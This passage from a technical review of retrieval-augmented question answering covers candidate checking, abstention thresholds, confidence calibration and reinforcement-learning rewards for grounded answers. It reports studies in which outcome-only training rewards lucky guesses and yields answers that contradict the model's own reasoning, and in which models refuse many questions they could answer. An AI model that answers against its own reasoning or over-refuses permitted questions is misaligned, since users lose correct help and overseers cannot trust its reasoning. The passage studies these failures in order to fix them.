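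Rejecting a correct answer that the passage doesn't establish is sensible in a test of support, but it counts as an error in a test of correctness. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the model's errors on each of three question sets. Such answers accounted for 42 of the 100 errors on TriviaQA and 23 on Natural Questions. Models trained only on general entailment data were poor at checking answers on their own, but their scores were useful when combined with the answering model's confidence.

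To choose between several candidates, a system can score each one separately:

score(a) = p(entailment) − p(contradiction)

Suppose Chenoweth gets 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and Grande gets 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Grande wins, perhaps because the model did not account for the word "Broadway" when it checked her. The model scores each candidate in a separate call, so it may apply a requirement strictly to one and loosely to another.

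In tests by Hsia and colleagues, entailment scoring was the strongest alternative to JCA for Gemma on all three datasets but the weakest for Llama on two of them. Giving the entailment scorer a list of requirements didn't reliably help when the model still scored each candidate alone. The list raised Llama's accuracy on SituatedQA from 59.6% to 78.3%, but on AmbigQA it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 90.8% to 79.4% and Gemma's from 83.9% to 68.0%.

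*Improving JEV Entailment Reranking with Span Readouts and Selective Adaptation* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing an answer, using the same trained models and questions. When the models were given all the options together, they answered about 79% of questions correctly on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and 71% to 74% on SocialIQA, which covers social situations. When they scored each option separately by entailment, they answered 65% to 73% correctly on PIQA and 57% to 61% on SocialIQA.

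This test had no passages, and the question itself served as the text that had to entail the answer. A question rarely entails its own answer, which may have put separate scoring at a disadvantage. A retrieval system might lose less accuracy with separate scoring.

### Searching for evidence that separates the options

All these methods depend on passages that distinguish the candidates, and an ordinary search may not find any. For example, if the question is which disease causes severe anaemia at birth, a passage stating that a disease causes severe anaemia is relevant, but it doesn't settle the question unless it also gives the age at which symptoms appear.

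Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER*, have the model guess an answer first and use the guess to plan the search:

1. The model reads the question and options. It writes a provisional answer, the features that separate the leading options, and the evidence it would expect to find if the answer is right.
2. It writes three search queries. One looks for support for the provisional answer, another for criteria that separate the leading options, and the third for information about the key features in the question.
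3. The system retrieves five passages for each query and merges them. The model then answers without seeing the provisional answer.

In the anaemia example, the provisional answer was wrong. The second and third queries found evidence about the age of onset, which led the model to the correct answer.

| Average over four models | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | HYPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71.0% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
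| MMLU-Med | 78.6% | 77.5% | 81.1% |

HYPER had the best average on both tests among the 11 methods compared. The four models had 3 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gained much less, scoring 93.0% on MedQA closed-book and 93.5% with HYPER.

Searching for evidence that supports a provisional answer can confirm a wrong one. HYPER's provisional answer was wrong or unreadable in 2,560 of 9,448 cases, and its final answer repeated the mistake in 41.3% of those. HYPER was 39.8% accurate in these cases, compared with 39.3% for plain retrieval and 41.9% for a method that searches with three paraphrases of the question. When the provisional answer was right, HYPER was 91.9% accurate and plain retrieval was 85.5% accurate.

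By these figures, nearly all of HYPER's net gain over plain retrieval came from questions where the model's first guess was correct. It mainly helped by keeping unhelpful passages from turning right answers into wrong ones. The query for distinguishing criteria did the most to correct wrong guesses, since removing it lowered accuracy on questions where the first guess was wrong from 39.8% to 36.6%.

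HYPER and JCA address different errors. HYPER can supply a missing fact, while JCA can make better use of a fact already in the passages. A system could run them one after the other, but neither paper tests the combination.

### A procedure and its cost

For a system with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the results favour the version of JCA that checks all the candidates in one call:

1. Collect the candidates. If the question has no listed options, take them from the passages or from several runs of the system.
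2. In a call that contains only the question, list the requirements. Put each date, version, role or place on its own line.
3. In a second call, check every candidate against every requirement. Ask for a quotation with each "satisfied" or "violated", and use "not stated" when there is none.
4. In a third call, give the model the question and the completed checks but not the passages. Ask it to choose a candidate and name the requirement that decided the matter.
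5. If the choice depends on something "not stated", search for that fact or pass the question to the part of the system that decides whether to abstain.

A search agent can look for missing evidence during step 3. *FineVerify* (2026) prompts the checker to search for each statement before recording it as "not found". It also allows the checker to use the agent's earlier explanation to write queries, but not as evidence. After the run, an engineer can calculate the share of the question's requirements that appear in the queries directly supporting the answer, a measure from Sang and colleagues.

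Hsia and colleagues measured the costs for Qwen3-30B on 25 AmbigQA questions. The averages per question are:

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment scoring | 2.2 | 94,069 | 4 | 9.2 |
| JCA, one check per candidate | 4.2 | 96,030 | 733 | 28.8 |
| JCA, all candidates checked together | 3.0 | 43,090 | 888 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning version, one call | 1.0 | 41,485 | 1,424 | 23.9 |

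Separate checks take n + 2 calls for n candidates, so a question with four options needs six calls, four of which include all the passages. Running those four in parallel saves time but not tokens. Checking the candidates together always takes three calls, and only one includes the passages, which is why it uses hardly more input than a single call to the reasoning version. The token counts and times for JCA leave out the short call that lists the requirements.

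HYPER adds two calls and two searches to plain retrieval. Chang and colleagues measured its total running time on 1,273 MedQA questions at 529 seconds, compared with 356 seconds for plain retrieval.

Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how often near-misses occur. With the three-call version of JCA, Qwen answered about 32 more questions correctly per 1,000 on AmbigQA, and 126 more per 1,000 on SituatedQA, than with step-by-step prompting. JCA makes two extra calls per question, so each additional correct answer took about 63 extra calls on AmbigQA and 16 on SituatedQA. But every question in these sets has a plausible near-miss. If only one question in ten did, and JCA made no difference to the others, each additional correct answer would take ten times as many extra calls.

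A system can reduce that cost by running the checks only when the passages name several plausible answers and the question contains a condition such as a date, version or role. If a reasoning model is available, it is simpler to try that first, because in these tests one call to it cost about as much as JCA and left little for JCA to improve. The checks may still be worth running with a reasoning model when someone, such as a doctor, has to review the answer and needs to see which requirement ruled out each alternative.

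## Deciding whether to answer, search again or abstain

A check of the *Wicked* question may leave the deciding requirement marked "not stated". The system can then answer anyway, search again, or abstain. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer is right with probability p, its average score is

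p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. A system that answers at p = 0.7 loses half a point per question on average, although most of its answers are right.

More generally, if a right answer earns G, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining scores A, the system should answer when

p > (L + A) / (G + L)

If abstaining sends the question to a person, and taking up that person's time loses half a point, A is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.7. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point and abstaining loses nothing, the threshold is 0.5.

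Another search is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the penalty for searching. Suppose p is 0.6, so the system would abstain. One more search has an even chance of finding a passage that raises p to 0.95, where answering is worth 0.75 points, and otherwise changes nothing. The search therefore gains 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 points on average, and the system should search if the penalty is smaller than that.

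*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) describes a controller that applies rules of this kind after each search. By default, it answers if it estimates at least a 50% chance that the model will answer correctly. Otherwise, it searches again if it estimates at least a 10% chance that one more search would make the question answerable, and it rewrites the query first if the last search found little new. When another search isn't worthwhile, it gives its best answer or abstains.

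With the model gpt-oss-120b on six sets of 100 questions, the controller averaged an F1 of 0.572, compared with 0.555 for a fixed schedule of repeated searches, and used 39% fewer tokens. But wrong answers and abstentions both get an F1 of zero, so these results don't show how well the controller would do when wrong answers are penalized more than abstentions. With the payoffs above, its 50% threshold would be too low.

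### Why confidence must follow the evidence

A threshold of 0.8 works only if p is accurate for the passages now in the prompt. Suppose a model answers the same question with four different sets of passages. The table gives its success rate with each set and two possible confidence estimates.

| Passages | Success rate | Constant estimate | Estimate that follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
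| Set 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Set 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Set 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The constant estimate of 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the model is right half the time overall. But it would make the system abstain every time, even with sets 3 and 4, where nine out of ten answers would be right.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, split the error in a way that exposes this problem. For one question,

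mean squared error = (mean confidence − mean success rate)² + variance of (confidence − success rate)

The first term is the error in the question's average, and the second is the error in how confidence changes as the evidence changes. The terms are 0 and 0.16 for the constant estimate, and 0.01 and 0.01 for the other estimate. A perfectly calibrated system can still have a large second term.

### Sources of confidence

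For a multiple-choice question, the quickest confidence score to get is the probability of the chosen label. It takes no extra model calls, but it is affected by any bias the model has toward particular labels, and the label probabilities add up to 1 even when the passages support none of the options. For a written answer, a system can use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A low score may only mean that the model could have worded the answer differently.

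A model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage even when its token probabilities aren't available. But the percentage depends on the prompt, and the model may be no better at judging its answer than it was at choosing it.

Agreement among samples is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If 10 of 16 answers are "Gus Van Sant", agreement is 0.625. Calculating this requires 16 generations. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. If a model misreads a passage and gives the same wrong answer every time, agreement is 1.

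Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, compared these sources on short factual questions. They used a LLaMA model in English and a Qwen model in Chinese, with a mix of helpful and unhelpful passages. The table gives Brier scores, excluding questions the model refused to answer.

| Passages in the prompt | English, stated | English, agreement | Chinese, stated | Chinese, agreement |
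|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.075 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.242 | 0.150 |

Agreement did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Scores for stated confidence varied widely with the wording of the request. With no passages, they ranged from 0.225 to 0.445 across four versions of the English prompt.

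One helpful passage greatly improved the scores for agreement, and adding ten unhelpful ones to it hardly changed them. Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right and nearly always confident gets a good (low) Brier score even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The remaining option is a separate verifier, which can be a different model that reads the question, the passages and sometimes the proposed answer. It adds a model call and needs its own testing, but it may not make the same mistakes as the first model.

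### Correcting the scale with Platt scaling

Whatever the source, an engineer can compare the raw scores with results on questions whose answers are known, and correct them. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, w and b. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, write it as

c′ = σ(w · logit(c) + b)

where c is the original confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model is overconfident and the fit gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.5.

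| Original confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system would have accepted the answer at 0.95 before the correction and now rejects it.

Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as w is positive. If the answer at 0.95 was wrong and the one at 0.80 was right, the wrong one still has the higher score, so any threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one. Platt scaling therefore changes neither AUROC nor accuracy on the most confident 30% of questions. To improve the ranking, the system needs better information about each question.

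### SuffiCE: learning when the evidence is enough

Li and colleagues propose SuffiCE, a method that trains a model to estimate its chance of success before it answers. They define an evidence state as a question paired with a particular set of evidence, and they built several states for each problem in three datasets.

In MIMIC, which contains real emergency admissions, the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. In MedQA, it names a diagnosis in its own words. For both, every state contains the patient's history and some combination of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. MuSiQue questions depend on three linked facts, and each state contains from none to all three of the paragraphs that supply them. Unless the model sees only the question, distractor paragraphs bring the total to three, so the model can't infer from the amount of text how many of the needed paragraphs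 it has.

The method has three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model answers each state ten times. The share of right answers is the success rate p̂.
2. A second copy reads the same state and chooses A, meaning it has enough information to answer correctly, or S, meaning it should seek more. Its confidence c is the softmax probability of A, calculated over these two letters alone.
3. Training adjusts the second copy to reduce the loss −p̂ · ln c − (1 − p̂) · ln(1 − c).

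The loss is lowest when c equals p̂. If four of the ten answers were right, the loss is 0.67 at c = 0.4 and 1.42 at c = 0.9. Li and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error is at most half the gap between the average loss and its minimum, so reducing the loss limits both terms of the error. After training, the estimate takes a single pass and no sampling.

The table compares the untrained estimate with Platt scaling and SuffiCE. These Brier scores use the success rate over ten answers instead of a single right or wrong outcome, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

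| Dataset and model | Brier, untrained | Brier, Platt | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
| MIMIC, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.689 | 0.819 |
| MIMIC, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.761 | 0.830 |
| MedQA, Kimi K2.6 | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
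| MedQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
| MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| MedQA, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.752 | 0.828 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.779 | 0.818 |

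SuffiCE had the best scores throughout, but in 11 of the 12 rows, Platt scaling alone achieved more than half of the improvement in Brier score with only two fitted parameters. The stronger argument for SuffiCE is that it also improves the ranking, which Platt scaling can't do.

In one MedQA case, for example, a two-day-old boy has Hirschsprung disease, a lack of nerve cells in part of the bowel. His X-ray shows an obstruction, but only his biopsy establishes the cause.

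| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained estimate | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the untrained estimate would let the model answer from the history alone, while SuffiCE would make it wait for the biopsy.

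On MuSiQue questions where each fact leads to the next, the model's success rate was only 0.06 when it had just the first two supporting paragraphs. The untrained estimate was 0.71, and SuffiCE's was 0.16. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that SuffiCE measures whether the chain of facts is complete. However, success was also high when an earlier paragraph was missing but the last one was present, and SuffiCE's confidence rose there too. It seems to have learned which paragraph lets the model answer correctly, rather than whether every step has support. The method also counts a correct answer from stored knowledge as a success.

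A confidence score can rank answers well even when none of them clear the threshold. When a model answered only the tenth of MuSiQue states with the highest SuffiCE confidence, 68.9% of its answers were right. With the payoffs above, those answers would lose an average of 0.56 points each, so the model would do better to abstain in all of those states.

Training on varied evidence was essential. When Qwen3.5-9B trained for the same number of steps on complete evidence only, its Brier score on MIMIC was 0.130, slightly worse than with no training. SuffiCE's calibration also transferred poorly to a new dataset. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5-9B ranked MIMIC cases better than before (AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.746), but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167 because it was too cautious. Platt scaling on some local cases might correct this, since the error is mainly in the scale of the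 model's scores.

A different model can estimate whether the answering model will succeed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success, and Qwen's predictions had Brier scores at least as good as Kimi's own on all three datasets. The 4-billion-parameter model did much worse. All these tests used prepared evidence with thinking turned off, so it is unclear how well SuffiCE would guide a search agent that gathers its own evidence.

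### SURE-RAG: checking support passage by passage

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) estimates whether the passages support a proposed answer, not whether the answer is correct. A small verifier takes the question, the answer and one passage at a time, and outputs the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it, or does neither.

Simple ways of combining these scores can fail. A system that uses only the highest support score will accept an answer when one passage looks convincing but another necessary fact is missing. Averaging can hide a decisive refutation. If one passage has a refutation score of 0.95 and four others have 0.02, the average is only 0.21.

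SURE-RAG instead calculates several features from the whole set, such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. A logistic regression uses them to label the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. The selective score is

s = P(supported) − β · u

where u combines several signs of uncertainty and β sets the size of the penalty. Like the score for conflicting health pages, it can rank a less probable answer higher if the evidence for it is more consistent. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and s reaches a chosen threshold.

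One test alters HotpotQA examples by removing or replacing necessary passages, or by changing the answer so that the passages contradict it. Risk here is the share of accepted answers that the passages don't support.

| Method | Risk at 30% coverage | Risk at 50% | Risk at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 31.8% | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Average score | 25.9% | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4% | 36.0% | 54.6% |

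SURE-RAG's advantage disappears at 70% coverage, which is almost inevitable on this test. Judging from the published counts, only about a third of the examples have full support, so even a perfect verifier would have a risk of about 52% if it had to accept 70% of them. The result at 30% coverage is therefore more informative.

SURE-RAG scored 0.895 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels, compared with 0.889 for a simpler model that read all the passages together. But SURE-RAG also used retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the test. Without them, its macro-F1 was 0.837, below the simpler model's. Like other methods that read each passage separately, SURE-RAG can also miss support that requires combining two passages.

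SURE-RAG beat GPT-4o on the HotpotQA test, 0.895 to 0.728. But on HaluBench, which tests whether a verifier can find answers that don't fit their source text, SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.334, while GPT-4o's was 0.739. A team should therefore test a verifier on answers from its own system before relying on it.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

Unhelpful passages can also make a model refuse too often. Zhou and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model could answer them from memory. With no passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.7% of all questions and none of those it could answer. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 36.3% of all questions and 35.5% of those it could answer. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it refused none.

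Training a model to refuse can make this worse. One method, R-tuning, teaches a model to say it doesn't know whenever it would get a question wrong. With ten unhelpful passages, the trained model refused 67.8% of the questions it could have answered. Another version learned from examples that contained unhelpful passages, and answered if it knew the answer from memory. It refused 27.0% of those questions, but it relied too little on good evidence. With one helpful passage among ten, it refused 23.0% of all questions, and its overall accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 86.3% for the model without refusal training.

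Zhou and colleagues also tried a rule that compares the model's uncertainty with and without passages. If the model seems to know the answer from memory, the system can use that answer. It applies a refusal threshold only when neither source seems adequate. For the untrained model with ten unhelpful passages, the rule cut refusals of answerable questions to 28.2%, from 77.0% with a single refusal threshold. But this test favours the rule, because memory is the right source whenever every passage is unhelpful. The rule could make answers worse when the model is confident in outdated memories and the passages are accurate.

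### What a risk guarantee covers

A threshold may have worked on past questions by chance. Risk-control methods account for this by choosing thresholds on a calibration set of questions with known answers and testing whether the results are good enough to trust.

Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, set two thresholds together. The system first answers closed-book and accepts the answer if its uncertainty is below the first threshold. If not, it retrieves passages and accepts the new answer if its uncertainty is below the second. Otherwise, it abstains. The guarantee is

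P(error rate among accepted answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, at least 90% of possible calibration sets would give a threshold at which the true error rate among accepted answers is no more than 10%. This limit applies to accepted answers as a group, so an individual answer may have less than a 90% chance of being right.

Suppose a pair of thresholds accepts 200 calibration answers, 12 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the target, there would be only about a 3% chance of so few errors, which is good evidence that the rate is lower. With 16 errors, the chance would be about 21%, so the evidence isn't strong enough, even though the observed rate of 8% is below the target. BalanceRAG runs this test on many pairs, limits the chance of approving any pair whose true error rate is above the target, and chooses the approved pair that accepts the most answers.

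On TriviaQA with an error target of 15%, Llama-3.2-3B gave 2,073 correct accepted answers with BalanceRAG, 1,876 when it always retrieved, and 1,371 when it never did. On Natural Questions with the same target, always retrieving did better, with 489 correct accepted answers compared with 447 for BalanceRAG. BalanceRAG's joint thresholds help most when the model can answer many of the questions without retrieval.

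BalanceRAG can also cap how often the system uses retrieval, but in the published figures the cap seems to apply to the answers accepted from retrieval, not to the searches. With a 30% cap on TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 48.7% of the questions closed-book, so by the procedure above it must have searched for the other 51.3%. It accepted answers from retrieval on 25.0% of the questions, which is within the cap.

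Conformal methods also use a calibration set, and some of them filter individual claims within an answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, score each claim by how well it matches the retrieved passages. For each of n calibration answers, they find the highest score of any unsupported claim, then sort these values from lowest to highest. For a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the value at position

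k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 30 answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the cut-off is the highest score that any unsupported claim received. The system removes every claim that scores below the cut-off. The aim is for at least 95% of new answers to contain no unsupported claims, but an answer with no claims left also counts as a success.

Counting empty answers as successes makes a large difference. With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, only 17.2% of answers had any content left at the 95% target. Of those, 89.1% were fully supported, but the figure rises to 98.1% if empty answers count as successes. Across two models and three datasets, between 17.2% and 60.2% of answers had any content left. These figures are rough because each dataset supplied only 60 questions.

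Both kinds of guarantee assume that new questions and evidence come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new search index, a different reranker or a change in the documents can break this assumption even if the language model and the users' questions stay the same. For example, if a new reranker favoured a fluent but outdated drug guide, the model would give more wrong answers with high confidence, and the old thresholds would accept them. A team should recalibrate after any such change, using answers from the complete updated system. The guarantee also depends on what counts as correct in the calibration set. Jia and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if its meaning was similar enough to the reference answer's, a test that a close but wrong answer might pass.

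### When decisions don't follow confidence

A well-calibrated estimate is useful only if the system acts on it. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability, search for more information, or decline because nobody could know.

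| Evidence in the prompt | Chose to answer | Average distance of stated probability from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.5% | 4.7 points |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% | 7.7 points |

The share of answers rose by 48 percentage points, while stated probabilities moved an average of only 3 percentage points further from 50%. Neither average would justify an answer at the 0.8 threshold. In a related test on 24 events, a panel whose numbers were all invented had about the same effect as a real one.

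The experiment shows that the decision to answer can change a great deal while stated confidence hardly changes. It doesn't show that well-calibrated models act badly, because the stated probabilities were poor predictions. The prompt also specified no penalty for wrong answers and called for a "best directional probabilistic call", so a model that answered "58%" may have been following instructions.

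The models seemed able to recognise the problem when asked. Asking them to judge first whether a question was predictable reduced the share they answered from 54.0% to 10.2%, whereas telling them to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The effect varied greatly between models. A retrieval system may also behave differently, because these questions called for forecasts and didn't have answers in the passages, but testing only its confidence wouldn't reveal the fault.

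One remedy is to have ordinary code, instead of the model, compare the model's calibrated confidence with the threshold and choose the action. Either way, the test should record the action as well as the confidence. It should try each question both with passages that settle the answer and with passages that only look relevant. The test needs both because a system that always abstains would get a perfect score if the passages never settled the answer.

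We can use the same payoffs to compare systems. Suppose one system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 51 right, while another answers 80 and gets 66 right. The first scores 51 − 4 × 9 = 15 points. The second scores 66 − 4 × 14 = 10, even though it gives more right answers.

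## Training models to follow their evidence

Training can change how a model uses its passages, but not always for the better. In RAG-Stress, the search agents trained by reinforcement learning gave the planted wrong answer more often than any other group, possibly because of what their training rewarded.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times. A program scores each attempt, called a run, and training makes high-scoring runs more likely. For search agents, the score often depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer.

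### What the reward pays for

Suppose a model answers the question about the 1998 *Psycho* in four separate runs. In this example, a run is supported if its reasoning draws the answer from a passage. The table compares three rewards. The first gives 1 point for a right answer. The second adds 0.5 for support whether or not the answer is right, and the third adds 0.5 for support only if the answer is right.

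| Run | Right? | Supported? | Outcome only | Support added | Support counts only if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Sant, from the passage on the 1998 film | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Van Sant, a lucky guess | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hitchcock, from the passage on the 1960 film | No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another director, a guess | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct answer supported by the evidence. Adding a reward for support distinguishes the two, but it also rewards well-sourced answers that are close to correct but wrong.

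That reward matters most on hard questions. Many of the methods below use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each run's reward with the average for the same question and reinforces the runs above it. If all four runs were wrong and only one cited the 1960 film, the second reward would reinforce that run's answer, "Hitchcock". The third would give every run zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

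Agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in how they use evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Search-R1, a search agent with 7 billion parameters. One was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other was also rewarded for correct formatting. The two versions averaged 43.1% and 43.6% across seven question sets. But a judging model rated the first agent's reasoning as making proper use of the retrieved text 60.8% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the second. The second agent often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

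### CLARity: matching the answer to the reasoning

Outcome-only training can also detach a multiple-choice answer from the reasoning before it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained a model this way on Chinese law exam questions, some of which have several correct options. Accuracy rose, but the share of replies whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option went from 7% to 31%. The contradictions took three forms, shown here with the *Psycho* question:

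| Kind of mismatch | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | Rejects every option | Van Sant |
| Over-selection | Accepts both Hitchcock and Van Sant | Van Sant |
| Dissociated answer | Concludes that it was Van Sant | Hitchcock |

Most of the increase came from over-selection and dissociated answers.

Their remedy, CLARity, uses a second model to read the reasoning without the final answer and list the options that the reasoning supports. Training penalises the first model if this list is unclear or doesn't match its answer. The second model needs no legal or medical knowledge, since it only has to recognise statements such as "B is invalid". Unlike the fine-tuning on option verdicts described earlier, CLARity needs no worked examples from a stronger model.

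Training has two stages. The first uses 500 questions and rewards the model for discussing one option at a time, whether or not its answer is right. The second drops that requirement and rewards correct answers and consistency. Partway through, the system turns each option of the easiest questions into a true-or-false statement and regroups the statements into harder questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,400 legal and 10,200 medical questions. The table shows the share of answers that were right and the share that were both right and consistent with the reasoning.

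| Training | Law, right | Law, right and consistent | Medicine, right | Medicine, right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 42.5% |
| Outcome-only | 58.5% | 45.0% | 63.6% | 57.8% |
| Reward for error-free reasoning | 54.7% | 42.0% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| CLARity | 56.4% | 54.4% | 66.2% | 63.3% |

After outcome-only training, 285 of the 1,236 right answers in law contradicted their own reasoning. After CLARity, 42 of 1,192 did.

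Lin and colleagues report that CLARity improves accuracy by 7.5 points over outcome-only training, but they use a stricter measure that counts correct answers only if they are also consistent. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two subjects, was 61.1% with outcome-only training and 61.3% with CLARity. In medicine, most of the gain on the stricter measure came from training on the regrouped questions, which raised the score to 62.4% without the consistency reward.

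The questions also came without retrieved passages. A model that misreads a passage and then chooses the option its misreading supports would satisfy the checker.

### Answer-consistent training and ranking

Shuffling the options is another way to test whether the answer follows from the reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases a reward on this test. The model reasons and answers, then answers again from the same reasoning after the options are shuffled. It gets the full bonus only if both answers are correct and have the same text.

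All the tests used questions about images and videos. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,200 examples and compared the results with those of outcome-only training on the same data. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two math benchmarks. On MMVU, one of the video benchmarks, the model kept its answer after a shuffle 74.6% of the time, up from 49.8%.

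That second figure partly depends on how the model words its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "the answer is C", a model that follows it faithfully will still choose C after the shuffle, even though C now labels a different answer. The reward therefore trains the model to reason about the options' content instead of their letters. That would also be useful in a retrieval system, but these results don't show how much it would help.

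Ranking can reward good reasoning without rewarding wrong answers. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) have a judging model rank only the runs that reached the right answer. Each of these runs starts with a reward of 1, and wrong runs get zero. With three correct runs and no ties, the best gains 0.5 and the worst loses 0.5, so the total rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

Their tests also used questions with images:

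| Training | Right | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Outcome-only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Judge scores each run separately | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Judge ranks the right runs | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of the gain was in answers that agreed with their reasoning.

### CTRL-RAG: rewarding use of the passages

A retrieval system also needs the reasoning to agree with the passages. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much a response depends on its evidence by removing one supporting passage at a time. If y is the response, q the question and D the full set of passages, its evidential contribution is

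E(y) = log p(y | q, D) − min_i log p(y | q, D without d_i)

where d_i runs over the passages that the training data marks as supporting the answer. The minimum picks out the passage whose removal makes the response least likely. The reward is E(y) / √T for a response of T tokens, or zero if E(y) is below a threshold.

Suppose a 16-token response has a log-probability of −4 with all the passages and −12 without the passage on the 1998 *Psycho*. That passage's contribution is 8, so the response's reward is 8 / √16 = 2. A response from memory would be almost as likely without the passage, so it would get little or no reward.

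This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The full method therefore rescales it to between 0 and 1 across the runs for each question, then multiplies it by 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. This is stricter than the third reward in the *Psycho* table, because a right answer that barely uses the passages can also get zero.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows average accuracy over seven test sets and accuracy on one of them, PRGB, which uses placeholders to keep the model from answering from memory.

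| Reward | 8B, average | 8B, PRGB | 30B, average | 30B, PRGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| Right answer | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
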